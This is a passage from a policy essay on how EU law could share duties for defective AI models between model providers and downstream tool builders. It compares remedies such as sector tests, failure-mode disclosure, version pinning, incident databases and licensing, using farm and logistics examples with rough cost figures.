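Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, divide the risks in a similar way, without the arithmetic. They argue that blocking prohibited content works better in the model than in every tool built on it, while other risks appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools and data. They also point to companies that neither provide the model nor build the tool, such as the owner of an outside service that an AI agent uses. A warehouse agent might rely on a faulty online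 floor plan, which heavier duties on the model provider would not correct.

### Shared duties after release

Supply chains change faster than laws do, so Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue for "value-chain neutrality" in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. Under this principle, the law should not favour one way of organising the chain over another without a good reason, such as making clear who is accountable.

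They see an advantage in giving one company the main responsibility before release, since this prevents several companies from repeating the same checks. After release, harms may arise in ways nobody planned for, and fixed roles can encourage companies to blame each other. Every company should then have to make sure that it and the others have the information they need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents quickly.

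Meyers and colleagues found a clear gap in the current rules. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the model rules do not specifically require it to warn firms that build tools on that model. In the conversion example, the AI Office might learn of the error while 999 firms kept selling tools that contained it.

Amazon and Microsoft were among the members of the think tank CERRE that supported the paper or contributed to it, though they bear no responsibility for its contents. The proposal would not simply benefit model providers, because it would give even the smaller ones duties after release. Its weakness is that a shared duty is hard to enforce if each company can say that another should have spoken first. Meyers and colleagues themselves ask for clearer consequences and a way to settle disputes. A narrower rule could require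 a company to pass on a serious defect within a fixed number of days of learning about it.

They also suggest that the number of users may be a better sign of systemic risk than training compute. The cost example supports a similar point about ordinary defects, since the case for correcting the model depends on how many tools share the fault. However, counting users is difficult for downloaded models because one download may end up in a thousand tools or in none.

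### Seven possible remedies

The remedies below differ in which of the four sources of harm they address: the base model, fine-tuning, the surrounding system or untested conditions. Version pinning lets a tool builder keep using one fixed version of a model.

| Remedy | Source of harm | Main cost | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector tests run by the model provider | Base model | Writing the questions and keeping them current | Easy, since anyone can run the tests |
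| Disclosure of failure modes | Base model | Staff time and perhaps lost sales | The provider can publish them beside the download |
| Notice of model updates | Surrounding system | Describing each change | Existing copies do not change, but users need to hear of defects |
| Version pinning | Surrounding system | Running old versions on servers | Automatic, but old defects remain |
| Incident sharing | All four, if someone notices the harm | Investigating reports and protecting secrets | The provider may not know whom to warn |
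| New high-risk categories | Fine-tuning, surrounding system and untested conditions | Compliance work for each tool builder | Works, because the main duties fall on the tool builder |
| Sector licensing | The same three | Approval before sale | Works if the licence covers the tool |

### Tests and known weaknesses

A model provider cannot write good questions about every sector, but it could test its model on questions that others have written. An agriculture ministry could turn official pesticide labels into a test, much as Reza and colleagues did with Bengali farming publications. If 40 sectors each supplied 300 questions and each answer cost one cent, a full run would cost €120. Most of the money would go to paying specialists to write and update the questions.

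Providers might train their models on published questions, and a good score would then prove little. The ministry could keep some questions secret and have an independent laboratory test the models on them. A tool builder would also need to repeat the test on its own fine-tuned version, because the original model's results would be weak evidence of how that version behaves. Williams and colleagues recommend that original developers supply or suggest tests for this purpose.

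Requiring model providers to disclose failure modes would give all tool builders a right that EU law grants only in certain high-risk cases. Teichmann proposes a standard document, often called a model card, with a section on limitations and known failures. American food law similarly requires the maker of an additive to tell food producers how to use it within safe limits. But an additive has far fewer uses than a language model, so its maker has an easier task.

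A provider should also have to list which subjects it has tested, so that it does not benefit from not looking for failures. A statement such as "we have not tested herbicide doses" takes almost no effort to write, and the software firm can use it to decide where to start testing.

### Updates and fixed versions

Notices of updates would help the logistics firm, but firms might ignore them if providers sent one for every small change. A law could limit the duty to changes likely to affect a tool's output, as Colorado's does. The logistics firm would still have to repeat its tests, because a provider cannot know which words make a customer's forklift stop.

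Pinning gives the firm time to do so. Several commercial providers already offer dated versions and announce when they will withdraw them. If an old version costs €30,000 a month to run and 60 customers want it, each could pay €500 a month. A small tool builder might be willing to pay that for three months but not for three years.

However, a model version that doesn't change keeps its faults. A farm app that stays on the old version will go on converting units wrongly after the provider has corrected the new one. Regulators could let providers replace a dangerous version at once, but otherwise require them to keep both versions running for a period. If a tool builder has downloaded the model, the provider can only publish a warning, and the builder has to act on it. Meyers and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting models could pass on such warnings, since they often have a relationship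 with users that the provider lacks.

### Sharing incidents

A shared database would help companies recognise the same defect in different products. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each known flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Meyers and colleagues want a similar system for AI, with a standard form for reports. Under their proposal, companies would get time to repair a flaw before details became public, and assurance that sharing reports would not break competition law. Industry would have the first chance to set up the system, and the European Commission would step in if nobody did.

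Keeping companies' names confidential would encourage reporting, but it could also hide evidence from an injured worker. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and publish the defect without the company's name, while courts kept their power to order disclosure.

Food law offers a way to find the affected products. Food businesses in the EU must be able to say who supplied them with a food and which businesses they supplied it to. If tool builders kept similar records of the models and versions they use, as Williams and colleagues suggest, an authority could trace a faulty tool back to its model. Finding the other tools built on a freely downloaded model would be harder, because its provider has no list of customers. The authority would need a register of tools, or would have to ask tool builders to identify themselves.

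Incident sharing would do little for missed species, since such errors usually go unnoticed.

### New high-risk categories and licences

Making herbicide advice a high-risk use would require the software firm to test for accuracy and entitle it to a written agreement with its model supplier. Suppose full compliance costs the firm €50,000 in the first year and it charges €400 a year for the app. It would need 125 subscriptions to cover compliance alone. That expense could drive out tools for minor crops or languages with few speakers.

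Meyers and colleagues oppose adding many categories, because strict duties meant for a few systems would then apply to a large part of the market. A narrow category would largely avoid this problem, for example by covering tools that recommend a pesticide dose but not those that forecast yields or explain crop rotation. Covering tools for wildlife surveys would need a further change, because the Act's list focuses on risks to people.

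Licensing would go further by requiring approval before anyone could sell a tool. Similarly, in aviation, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft. A rule like this for sprayers could require testing the model, the dosing software and the nozzle together, including what happens when the model gives an absurd answer.

Software changes far more often than aircraft, and a slow approval process could delay safety fixes. Medicines regulators in the EU and UK reduce this problem by letting manufacturers notify them of minor changes and requiring approval only for major ones. A licensing authority would also need technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, and that its senior technical posts paid $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security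 Institute. Pesticide authorities already have people who understand doses, so they would be a better choice for licensing farm tools, with help from the AI Office on the model.

A licence is easiest to justify where no person sees the dose before the machine sprays it. A lighter version might be enough for an app that only advises. EU law already requires member states to run training and certification for people who give professional advice on pesticides. Regulators could require the app to pass a comparable examination on the pesticide labels of the country where the firm sells it. In the habitat case, instead of requiring a software licence, a planning authority could require an ecologist to check a sample of the photographs before it accepts the survey.
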